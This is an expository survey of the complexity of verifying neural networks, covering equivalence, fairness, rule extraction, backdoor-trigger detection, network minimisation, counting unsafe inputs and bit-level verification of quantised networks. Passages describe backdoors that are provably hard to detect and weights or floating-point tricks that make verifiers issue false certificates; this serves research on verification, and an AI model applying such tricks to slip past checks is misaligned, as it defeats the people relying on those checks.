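The network is not monotone in x₁: with x₂ = 0, raising the first input from x₁ = ½ to x₁′ = 1 lowers the output from y = ½ to y′ = −1. Linear programming can handle the strict inequality y > y′ by maximising y − y′ for each activation pattern, since a violation exists exactly when one of these maxima is positive.

The same construction covers several properties that people want to verify:

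| Property | The two runs | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence | f and g on the same input | the outputs differ by at least ε |
| Same top class | f and g on the same input | f and g rank different classes first |
| Monotonicity in xᵢ | f on two inputs that differ only in xᵢ | the larger xᵢ gives the smaller output |
| Non-interference | f on two inputs with the same public part | the outputs differ |
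| Counterfactual fairness | f on an input before and after a protected attribute flips | the class changes |

In non-interference, some inputs are public and the rest secret, and the output must not reveal anything about the secret ones.

Every violation in the table has a short certificate, so all five properties are in coNP. ε-equivalence is still in coNP when we measure the difference between outputs by Euclidean distance, although the condition is then no longer linear. Once we fix the activation patterns of both networks, the distance is a convex function on a polyhedron, so it is either unbounded or largest at a corner, and corners have short coordinates. Wurm uses this argument for a related privacy question, whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie close together.

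Copying doubles the number of ReLUs, which can square the number of activation patterns. The algorithm in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) avoids building the combined network. It splits the inputs into regions on which the first network is affine, then passes each region through the second.

### One gadget for five hardness proofs

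All five properties are coNP-complete, and a single network g built from a 3-SAT formula is enough to prove their hardness. Wurm constructs it using the function

clamp(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

which cuts t off at 0 and 1. A variable with input z gives the literal X the value clamp(2z − 1) and the literal ¬X the value clamp(1 − 2z). Each clause clamps the sum of its three literal values. If M is the sum of all m clause values, then

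g = ReLU(M − (m − 1))

When all inputs are 0 or 1, M is the number of true clauses. Rounding any other input to 0s and 1s, with ½ going to 0, never lowers M, because a literal that is false after rounding had the value 0 before, and so did a clause whose literals are all false after rounding. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M is therefore at most m − 1 and g is 0 on the whole input space. If it is satisfiable, g is 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at (½, …, ½), where all literals have the value 0.

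Each row of the next table turns g into an instance of one property. If g is 0 everywhere, the property holds, and otherwise it fails:

| Property | Instance | What happens where g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence, for ε ≤ 1 | g and the constant 0 | the outputs differ by 1 |
| Same top class | a network with constant outputs (1, 0), and one with outputs (½, g) | the second network switches to class 2 |
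| Monotonicity in t | ReLU(g − t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 | the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises |
| Non-interference | g, with every input secret | the output is 1, but it is 0 elsewhere |
| Counterfactual fairness | outputs 1 and 2 − 2·ReLU(g + t − 1), where flipping the attribute replaces t by 1 − t | the class is 2 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1 |

The first row also proves that exact equivalence is coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved the result for ε-equivalence with a different reduction. They take a network and a linear specification and build a second network that differs from the first by ε or more only where the specification is met. The complexity of checking whether two networks give the same top class was unknown until Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) settled it in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. They first had to prove that reachability stays NP-complete when all inequalities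 are strict. The pair of networks in the table avoids this step because g passes the threshold of ½ by a clear margin.

Allowing a tolerance ε makes equivalence harder to check for networks with one hidden layer. Exact equivalence is in P for these networks, while ε-equivalence over a box is coNP-complete. The hardness proof takes a one-layer network whose maximum is hard to compute, adds a constant that keeps its output positive, and compares it with the constant 0. With more layers, exact equivalence is hard too. Froese and colleagues show that for k ≥ 2 hidden layers, deciding whether a network computes a given function is coW[k−1]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension d, which means that the complementary question is W[k−1]-hard.

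Properties of equal complexity can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify in practice. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that bounds two networks separately and also bounds the difference between them layer by layer. For ε-equivalence, its median speedup over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. But bounding the difference didn't help verify that both networks give the same top class. Near a decision boundary, a tiny difference between the outputs can change the class, so a small bound on the difference does little to prove that the classes match.

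Non-interference has a similar problem with tiny differences. Wurm points out that a trained network will usually fail the exact property by a margin too small to matter. As a replacement, he proposes that for every input from one group there should be an input from the other group with nearly the same output. That pattern is ∀∃, so the property is in Π₂P, and he concludes that the more useful property costs one alternation. But a tolerance doesn't require an alternation. The condition

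|f(p, s) − f(p, s′)| ≤ δ for all public p and all secrets s and s′

also allows small differences, and two copies of the network are enough to check it.

### Rules extracted from a network

Some algorithms try to explain a network by extracting rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking such rules is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the conditions are intervals, general linear inequalities or statements such as "at least three of these five conditions hold". The result also covers monotonicity rules, which require an output not to fall when certain combinations of inputs rise.

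A set of rules is consistent if at least one ReLU network obeys all of them. Deciding consistency is trivially in P for monotonicity rules, because a network with constant output obeys every such rule, but it is coNP-hard for the if–then rules. Suppose one rule requires the output to be 0 everywhere, and another requires it to be 1 at every 0–1 input that satisfies a given formula. These two rules are consistent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The problem's input includes no network, so all the difficulty comes from the conditions in the rules.

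Wurm also shows that no finite set of if–then rules can completely describe a non-constant network. For any such network that satisfies the rules, there is a small box of inputs on which its output varies but each rule's condition either holds throughout or fails throughout. An extra layer can shift the inputs inside this box slightly and leave all others unchanged. The new network computes a different function, but inside the box it produces only outputs that the original network also produced there, so it satisfies the same rules.

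### Searching for a backdoor

A backdoored classifier works normally until its input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in one corner, and then always picks the attacker's class. Wurm defines detection as follows. An instance consists of a network, a target class, the input positions that the trigger overwrites, and a finite alphabet of values that it can write there. The question is whether

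there is a trigger such that, for all allowed inputs, the network picks the target class once the trigger is in place.

The problem has the quantifier pattern ∃∀. It is in Σ₂P because an algorithm can guess the trigger, which leaves an ordinary safety question. Wurm proves that the problem is Σ₂P-complete.

The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula whose variables fall into two groups, u and v. Deciding whether some assignment to u leaves the formula unsatisfiable, whatever the values of v, is a standard Σ₂P-complete problem. The network has one input per variable and two outputs:

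- class 1: M, which counts the true clauses as before
- class 2, the target: the constant m − ½

The trigger overwrites the inputs for u with zeros and ones. The network outputs the target class for every v exactly when no v makes all m clauses true.

For example, let the formula be (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v), so the target's output is 1½. The trigger u = 0 leaves the clauses v and ¬v, which can't both be true, so M is at most 1 and the target class always wins. With u = 1, both clauses are true, so M is 2 and class 1 wins.

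#### Triggers with continuous values

If the trigger can contain any real number, it can also use u = ½, which gives both u and ¬u the value 0. Wurm's example is a formula with the single clause u ∨ ¬u ∨ u. This formula is true for both truth values of u, so the network has no trigger made of zeros and ones. But at u = ½, M is 0, which is below the target's ½, so the answer changes from no to yes when real numbers are allowed.

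Wurm concludes that the reduction doesn't work for continuous triggers, and leaves open whether that version is also Σ₂P-hard. A small addition to his network shows that it is. For each trigger input u, add

6m · ReLU(½ − ReLU(½ − u) − ReLU(u − ½))

to the output for class 1. This is 6m times the "0 or 1" gadget from the NP-completeness proof, which measures how far a value between 0 and 1 is from the nearer endpoint. Rounding u changes the values of its literals by at most twice that distance. The formula contains 3m literals, so rounding can raise M by at most as much as the added term falls. If a continuous trigger works, the rounded one therefore works too, and triggers of zeros and ones behave exactly as before. Continuous and discrete triggers thus lead to equally hard problems, even though the answers for a particular network can differ.

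Wurm suggests that this difference may explain why detection methods that search for triggers by gradient descent sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. On his account, the search settles on in-between values that no real trigger can take. He doesn't test this, and it seems doubtful for images, because a pixel with 256 brightness levels can come very close to ½.

#### Why robustness checks are not enough

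With a fast verifier for safety questions, one could check each possible trigger in turn. A patch of 3 × 3 black or white pixels has 512 possible triggers, but a patch of 10 × 10 has about 10³⁰. An algorithm that makes only polynomially many checks, with polynomial time between them, can solve only problems in the class Δ₂P, which lies inside both Σ₂P and Π₂P. If a Σ₂P-complete problem were in Δ₂P, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that class. Unless this happens, any complete backdoor detector that relies on a robustness verifier needs more than polynomially many calls, or more than polynomial time between them, on some networks.

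This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out fast detection of the backdoors that attackers actually plant. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

Reversing the quantifiers gives the problem of deciding whether every allowed input has a small perturbation that changes its class. This problem is in Π₂P, but it is not known to be Π₂P-hard.

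### Finding a smaller equivalent network

Network minimisation is the problem of deciding whether a smaller network computes the same function as a given one. The pattern is again ∃∀, with a network in place of the trigger: there is a smaller network N′ such that N′(x) = N(x) for all x. Sontag's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the weights of N′ are unknown. If we only allow weights of polynomial length, an algorithm can guess N′ and check equivalence, which puts the problem in Σ₂P. It is open whether this restriction is necessary. Wurm lists minimisation with the ∃∀ pattern but under Π₂P, which is the class of the complementary problem of deciding whether the network is already as small as possible.

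The gadget g shows that minimisation is coNP-hard. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is constant and needs no hidden neurons. Otherwise g is bounded but not constant, so it is not affine and needs at least one. This lower bound leaves a gap below Σ₂P. For Boolean formulas, the corresponding problem is Σ₂P-complete, according to a 2026 paper by Reijo Jaakkola cited in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026). Froese and colleagues prove that reducing depth is also hard, since deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has an equivalent with one is W[1]-hard in d.

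Minimisation is still hard when a small error is allowed. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) shows that it is NP-hard to compute the fewest hidden neurons a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given network, which may be deeper. This holds for every fixed input dimension d, even d = 1. The error is an average over the whole input space (an Lᵖ norm).

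In the proof, the target network reads a truth assignment from the binary digits of its first input and outputs 1 on a tiny box around each satisfying assignment. A separate, very low bump ensures that the target is never exactly zero. The constant 0, which needs no hidden neurons, is a good enough approximation only if the formula is unsatisfiable, because then only the bump remains. Any other approximation with finite error must fade to 0 in every direction, and Lee shows that this takes at least d + 2 hidden neurons.

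The hard part of these instances is deciding whether the target is practically zero, which is a verification problem. The proof doesn't establish how hard it is to shrink a network already known to compute something substantial.

Practical methods produce a smaller network, but not necessarily the smallest. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) presents an algorithm that looks for ReLUs that are always on or always off for all valid inputs. These neurons are linear, so the algorithm can remove or merge them, and sometimes whole layers, without changing the function on those inputs.

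### Counting unsafe inputs

Finding one unsafe input doesn't show whether unsafe inputs are common. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study the violation rate, the share of allowed inputs that lead to a bad output. They restrict the inputs to a grid so that they can be counted. In one of their examples, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and a grid with steps of 0.01 has 101² = 10,201 points. Of these, 8,951 violate the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

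Counting the unsafe grid points is in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. Here each unsafe point is a certificate, which one can check by running the network. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, using a reduction from 3-SAT in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input.

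They take the reduction from Katz and colleagues and restrict the inputs to 0 and 1. They add that a finer grid would also work, but the count for this network can then include points like (½, ½, ½), which don't represent an assignment. The one-layer network by Sälzer and Lange reaches its target output only at inputs of zeros and ones that satisfy the formula, so its count is right on every grid that contains 0 and 1. Counting is therefore #P-complete even for one hidden layer.

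An exact count is at least as informative as a verifier's answer, since the network is safe exactly when the count is 0. It can also be much harder to obtain. For example, suppose a network has no ReLUs and outputs a weighted sum of inputs that are 0 or 1, with positive integer weights. Finding an input with output at most t is trivial for any t ≥ 0, since setting every input to 0 works. But if we could count the inputs with output at most t, we could subtract the number with output at most t − 1 to get the number with output exactly t. This is nonzero exactly when some of the weights add up to t, so we could solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Toda showed that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for a #P-complete problem can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including backdoor detection.

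Marzari and colleagues first tried an exact algorithm that repeatedly splits the input box until a verifier can confirm that each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the algorithm took more than three hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

Their approximate method, CountingProVe, follows a single random path through the splits. At each step it divides the box so that a sample of unsafe points falls about equally into both halves, and keeps one half at random. After s splits it counts the unsafe points in the remaining part exactly and multiplies by 2ˢ. On average, this gives the correct count even if the splits are uneven, because each unsafe point remains with probability 2⁻ˢ. The algorithm then divides the estimate by 2^β. By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the true count with probability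 at most 2^(−β). Taking the smallest of 350 runs with β = 0.02 gives a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the unsafe count.

One of the two-input networks had a true rate of 55.22 per cent, and the method returned an interval from 54.13 to 57.5 per cent in 34 minutes. Marzari and colleagues also tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. One safety property fails for 34 of these networks. For one of those 34, the method put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent after four hours.

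Simple random sampling can match this accuracy with far less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, however large the network is. This guarantee is probabilistic, but so is CountingProVe's, and CountingProVe used more than a million samples just to choose its splits.

Sampling can still measure a violation rate roughly despite #P-completeness, but very small rates and exact thresholds are hard. If one input in a billion is unsafe, 26,500 samples will almost certainly find none. Estimating the rate within any constant factor is NP-hard because it requires telling zero from a tiny positive number. Sampling also can't settle whether more than half of the inputs are unsafe when the true share is extremely close to half. Bournez and colleagues proved that this question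 is PP-complete even for networks three neurons wide.

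## Networks run in fixed-width arithmetic

The hardness results so far mostly assume that networks compute with exact real numbers. Hardware stores each value in a fixed number of bits and rounds most results, so a property proved for the exact network can fail for the network that actually runs.

### Rounding and overflow

A fixed-point format with b bits, f of them after the binary point, represents the numbers m/2^f for all integers m from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. For b = 8 and f = 4, these are the multiples of 1/16 from −8 to 7.9375. The machine rounds any result that lies between two of these numbers (down, in the examples below). A result outside the range overflows. Some machines clip it to the nearest end of the range, while others wrap it around, so that a result just above the top becomes negative.

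Consider this network for inputs z from 0 to 2:

y = ReLU(z − ⅓ · ReLU(3z))

In exact arithmetic y is always 0, so the property y ≤ 0.1 holds. The 8-bit format can't represent ⅓ exactly, so the machine rounds it to 5/16 = 0.3125. At z = 2 the machine computes 2 − 0.3125 · 6 = 0.125, which violates the property. At z = 3, outside the allowed region, 3z overflows. A machine that clips replaces 9 with 7.9375 and outputs 0.5625, while one that wraps around replaces it with −7 and outputs 3.

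A floating-point format contains the numbers ±(1 + k/2^p) · 2^E, where k is an integer from 0 to 2^p − 1 and the exponent E has a limited number of bits. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their magnitude. In single precision, where p = 23, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which, added from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds up a neuron's inputs.

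### False guarantees

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images that a verifier wrongly certifies as robust. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being classified differently. Tiny random changes to that second image were enough for rounding errors to change its class.

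Errors this small matter only when an input is almost exactly at the limit of what a verifier can certify. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a Lipschitz-based certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, his search found no counterexample to any certified test image.

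An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate some certificates. Murray added 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the combined effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes practically cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In single precision, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of these. His own certifier also bounds how far rounding can move the outputs, and requires the classifier's margin to cover this movement.

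Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the arithmetic they run in. A neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can switch on a backdoor in one precision but not another. One of their networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested detected this kind of backdoor.

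They also suspect that finding the order of addition that maximizes or minimizes a floating-point sum is NP-hard. If so, bounding even a single neuron on a single input is hard when the order can vary. Reachability would stay in NP, because a certificate can include the order along with the input.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner show in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that a network that is robust at one number of bits can lose that robustness at a higher one. A proof of robustness for one format therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in another.

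### Truth tables stored in single numbers

Verifying a network as it actually runs requires modelling its arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that reachability for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula and the instance gives the number of bits in binary. A bit-vector formula treats each machine number as a string of bits. It can apply AND, OR and NOT to these strings bit by bit, test the results for equality, and combine those tests with logical "and", "or" and "not".

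The reduction starts from quantified Boolean formulas, such as

for all u₁ there is an e such that for all u₂: (u₁ ∨ e ∨ u₂) ∧ (¬u₁ ∨ ¬e ∨ u₂)

Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. With k universal variables ("for all"), there are 2ᵏ combinations of their values. The reduction represents each variable by a string of 2ᵏ bits, which lists its value for every combination. The strings are exponentially long, but the number 2ᵏ takes only k + 1 binary digits to write. Here k = 2:

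| String | 1st bit | 2nd bit | 3rd bit | 4th bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ ∨ e ∨ u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬u₁ ∨ ¬e ∨ u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows contain only ones, so the formula is true. The value of e may depend on u₁ but not on u₂, so its first two bits must repeat in the second half. If e came first in the formula, its string would have to be 0000 or 1111. The string 0000 makes one clause false at the first position, and 1111 makes the other clause false at the second position, so that formula is false.

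The bit-vector formula evaluates the clauses at all 2ᵏ positions in one step. But bitwise operations never compare different positions, so they can't force u₁ to alternate or e to repeat. The network enforces these patterns with shifts and additions. In the model of Henzinger and colleagues, each neuron can shift its result right by a number of places specified in the instance, which divides the result by a power of 2 and rounds down.

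For k = 3, the string for u₂ is 00110011. The network shifts eight ones by two places to get 00111111 and by four places to get 00001111, then subtracts the second result from the first to get 00110000. Adding a copy shifted by four places gives 00110011. Each further addition would double the number of blocks, so an exponentially long pattern takes only polynomially many layers. The network copies the free bits of e in the same way.

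Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere (2013), in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, had already worked out how much such interactions matter in formulas without a network. They give the number of bits in binary and ask whether a formula has a solution:

| Operations besides equality | Complexity |
|---|---|
| bitwise operations only | NP-complete |
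| bitwise operations and shifts by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| bitwise operations and shifts by any constant, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |

The first problem is in NP because any satisfiable formula has a solution whose strings are no longer than the formula itself. A longer solution can be shortened by keeping one position where the strings differ for each unequal pair the formula compares, and deleting the rest.

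The last row implies that the problem Henzinger and colleagues studied is NEXPTIME-hard, because their networks can shift by any constant written in binary and the specification can relate each shifted output to the original string. They showed that the problem is in NEXPTIME but left its exact complexity open. Together, the two results make it NEXPTIME-complete.

### When bit-level hardness appears

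Alsmann and colleagues use a model without separate shift constants. Shifting by c places takes a weight of 2⁻ᶜ, whose denominator has c + 1 bits, so the instance can't directly specify exponentially long shifts. The construction by Henzinger and colleagues doesn't carry over unchanged, but PSPACE-hardness still holds, because shifts by one place are enough and a network can perform them by doubling a number. Fröhlich and colleagues make the strings for the universal variables count in binary from each position to the next, and allow an existential variable to change only where a universal variable that precedes it changes.

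Alsmann and colleagues compare networks whose weights are already in the machine format with rational networks that the machine still has to round. In the second case, the instance gives the number of bits in binary. Their classification is:

| Network and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed point, width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
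| Floating point, width in binary, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, both widths in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The first row matches the result for exact arithmetic, where reachability is NP-complete, but membership in NP is easier to prove here. The weights are written out in the machine format, so each number in an input has about as many bits as a weight. An algorithm can therefore guess the input, run the network and check the specification, without guessing an activation pattern.

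PSPACE-hardness therefore requires both a bit-vector specification and a width written in binary, unless NP = PSPACE. With a linear specification, Alsmann and colleagues argue that short certificates exist even when the width is in binary. (The shape of the network matters too: for quantised graph networks, according to Chernobrovkin et al. (2026), adding a global readout raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXPTIME.)

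Tools for quantised networks verify networks with a known, small number of bits, and these networks belong in the first row. The classification therefore doesn't support Henzinger and colleagues' view that their theorem partly explains why the tools handle only small networks. The network in their experiments used 6 bits. Their improved method solved 318 robustness questions about digit images, but only 88 without the step that simplifies a ReLU when interval bounds determine its behaviour.

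Exact floating-point verification is in NP, but it can still be slow in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

### Reading the numbers bit by bit

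To prove the PSPACE upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues have to handle exponentially long inputs in polynomial memory. They use a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only its current state. At each step the automaton reads one bit of every input and output, starting with the least significant bits, and checks whether the outputs match what the network would compute.

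For fixed-point numbers, this needs little memory because addition works bit by bit and the automaton only has to remember a carry. To check a multiplication by 3, it adds three times the current bit to the carry, compares the last bit of the sum with the corresponding bit of the result, and carries the rest. The carry never exceeds 2, however long the number is.

The automaton's computation depends from the start on whether each ReLU is on, but a number's sign is its last bit. The automaton therefore guesses the activation pattern at the beginning and checks it against the signs at the end. It also guesses how each result rounds and checks this against the part that rounding removes.

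A state consists of the current position, the carries, the activation pattern and the rounding information. There are exponentially many states, but each has a short description, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether one state may follow another. A second automaton checks the specification by recording, for each equation, whether the two sides have agreed so far. The network has a violating input exactly when the two automata, running together, can reach an accepting state. An algorithm can search for such a run in polynomial memory by guessing one step at a time and storing only the current state.

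#### Weights that don't fit the format

The carries stay small for a weight such as 3 or ⅜, but not for every rational weight. The machine rounds ⅓, for example, to f binary places, and f can be exponentially large. With f = 4, the example network outputs 2/16 for z = 2 and 1/16 for z = 1, so it moves the bits of a whole number four places to the right. With any even f, it moves them f places, as long as nothing overflows, and an automaton would have to store all the bits in between.

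This appears to break the proof, and perhaps the theorem. Suppose the format has f fractional bits, where f is exponentially large, and many times more bits in total. We can then read a long number as a table with f columns. Shifting by one place moves to the next cell in the row, and shifting by f places moves to the same column of the next row, so a bit-vector specification can check every cell against its neighbours. Deciding whether an exponentially large table has a valid filling is a standard NEXPTIME-complete problem. Alsmann and colleagues don't discuss this case. Their PSPACE bound seems to need an extra condition, for example that every weight has a short, finite binary expansion.

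#### Why floating point is harder

Floating-point addition isn't local even when the weights are simple. Before adding two numbers, the machine has to shift the smaller one to the right by the difference between their exponents, and the automaton has to store the bits that fall within this shift. If the number of exponent bits is constant, the longest shift is also constant, so the automaton can store these bits in its state. This covers, for example, bf16 and single precision, which both have 8 exponent bits but differ in precision.

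If the instance also specifies the number of exponent bits, the shifts can be exponentially long and the states no longer have short descriptions. The best known upper bound is then NEXPTIME, which comes from guessing the whole input and running the network on it. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether the problem is NEXPTIME-hard or whether a different algorithm can solve it in polynomial memory. The results of Fröhlich and colleagues make NEXPTIME-hardness plausible, since long shifts raise the complexity of bit-vector formulas from PSPACE to NEXPTIME. However, the shifts in floating-point addition depend on the data and are harder to control.

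### Are there short witnesses for linear specifications?

For linear specifications with the width written in binary, the certificate is again an input to the network. Such an input could be exponentially long, so Alsmann and colleagues show that if any input works, a short one does too. As in exact arithmetic, they take an input that works and form the linear program for its activation pattern. This program has a short solution, which they use as the certificate.

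The whole argument depends on this last step, which doesn't hold in general. Suppose the input specification is x = ⅓ and the fixed-point format has f = 2ᵏ fractional bits. The linear program has the short solution ⅓, but the format can't represent ⅓ exactly. The machine therefore rounds the ⅓ in the specification, and the only input that meets the specification is 0.010101…, with 2ᵏ binary places. The proof also assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, but writing down the rounded value of ⅓ takes time exponential in k.

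The linear program can also model a different network from the one the machine runs. With the example network's original weights, the program has no solution with y ≥ 0.1, but the 8-bit machine can output 0.125. Using the rounded weights would fix this example, but at large bit widths those weights are too long to write down, and the program would still ignore the rounding of intermediate results.

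This doesn't refute membership in NP, because a long number can have a short description, such as "⅓, rounded down". Such descriptions are enough for fixed-point networks if all weights and all coefficients in the specification have short binary expansions. If we measure every number in units of 1/2^f, all machine numbers are integers. After guessing the activation pattern and any overflows, we can write each rounding step from s down to h as h ≤ s < h + 1, where h is an integer. This gives an integer linear program with short coefficients, in which long numbers occur only in the constant terms and depend in a simple way on 2^f and 2^b.

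By a classical theorem, any such program that has a solution has one close to a corner of the region defined by its inequalities. A certificate can therefore consist of the corner and the short distance from it to the solution. Checking the certificate requires the remainders of 2^f and 2^b after division by short numbers, which can be computed in polynomial time by repeated squaring. The constant ⅓ in the specification x = ⅓ causes no difficulty here.

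When the bit width is written in binary, a weight of ⅓ becomes an exponentially long coefficient, so membership in NP remains unproved for rational weights in general. The question doesn't arise for formats with 8, 32 or 64 bits, because every input is short.

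## When unknowns are multiplied: the existential theory of the reals

Once we fix the activation pattern of a ReLU network, a verifier only has to add unknowns and multiply them by constants, which linear programming can handle. Linear programming can't handle products of two unknowns, which arise when the activation function is a polynomial such as x², or when the weights are unknown as well as the inputs.

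### A violation that no fraction can express

A network with a single squaring neuron computes y = x², and the only input between 0 and 2 that gives y = 2 is √2, which is irrational. A ReLU network that violates a linear specification always has a counterexample with polynomially many digits, but √2 cannot be written exactly with finitely many digits. The squaring function also has no linear pieces, so there is no activation pattern to guess.

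This alone doesn't put the problem outside NP, because an algorithm can check a short, exact description such as "the positive number whose square is 2". But a chain of k squaring neurons outputs 2 only at roots of a polynomial of degree 2ᵏ. When many unknowns depend on each other in ways like this, nobody knows a kind of short description that an algorithm can always check in polynomial time.

### The class ∃ℝ

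The existential theory of the reals (ETR) is the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given formula. The formula consists of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not". An example is

X² + Y² ≤ 1 and Y² ≥ 2X² − 1

which (0, 0) satisfies. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to ETR in polynomial time. (The logic of real addition, by contrast, allows multiplication only by constants.)

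*Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (Meer and Wurm, 2025) defines the class through systems of quadratic equations, which are as hard to solve as general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. A new variable u = x² turns x⁴ into u², and a new variable s turns the inequality p ≥ 0 into the equation p = s². The paper also uses a description of ∃ℝ that resembles the definition of NP. A problem is in ∃ℝ exactly when its yes-instances have certificates made of polynomially many real numbers, which an idealised machine with exact real arithmetic can check in polynomially many steps. For the squaring neuron, the certificate is √2, which the machine checks by squaring it.

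NP lies inside ∃ℝ because polynomial equations can express 3-SAT. The equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and (1 − x₁)x₂(1 − x₃) = 0 expresses the clause X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃. John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃ℝ lies inside PSPACE, which is much harder to show.

Most theorists believe that ∃ℝ differs from both NP and PSPACE. *Oracle Separations for ℝPH* (Hamm, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that it differs from PSPACE. The paper considers machines that can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions about a fixed set in one step. If the set is random, then with probability 1 some problem is in PSPACE but not in ∃ℝ. This does not prove that the two classes differ without an oracle, because random oracles also separate IP from PSPACE, and those classes are equal without one.

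### Sums and inverses are enough

Many hardness proofs for ∃ℝ start from a restricted problem called ETR-INV. Its variables lie between ½ and 2, and it allows only two kinds of constraint:

x + y = z and xy = 1

These can express general multiplication. An inversion constraint gives access to 1/x, and

1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x)

Inverting the right-hand side and subtracting x leaves x². Products then follow from squares, since 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². The constant 1 comes from x · x = 1, whose only solution in the allowed range is 1. The full proof also shifts and scales the variables to keep every intermediate value in range.

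Just two constraints can force an irrational solution. If x + x = y and xy = 1, then 2x² = 1, so x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and y = √2 ≈ 1.414.

### Polynomial activations

A network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons can express any ETR-INV instance. It has one input for each variable. The input specification contains the range limits and the sums, which are already linear. For each constraint xy = 1, the network outputs

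(x + y)² − x² − y²

and the output specification requires this to be 2. In the two-constraint example, the only input that meets both specifications is (1/√2, √2). Reachability for such networks is therefore ∃ℝ-hard. It is also in ∃ℝ, because a polynomial equation for each neuron describes a run of the network.

Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, proved that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation. We can adapt the one-layer construction to any of them. If p has degree r, the difference p(x + 1) − p(x) has degree r − 1, so repeated differences produce a quadratic q(x) = ax² + bx + c. Then

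q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y) + q(0) = 2axy

and the linear terms cancel. For p(x) = x³, a single difference gives q(x) = 3x² + 3x + 1, so six cubing neurons and a constant compute 6xy.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium by Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, lists reachability as ∃ℝ-hard for many other non-linear activations. Wurm proved in 2023 that reachability is NP-complete for piecewise linear activations that aren't linear.

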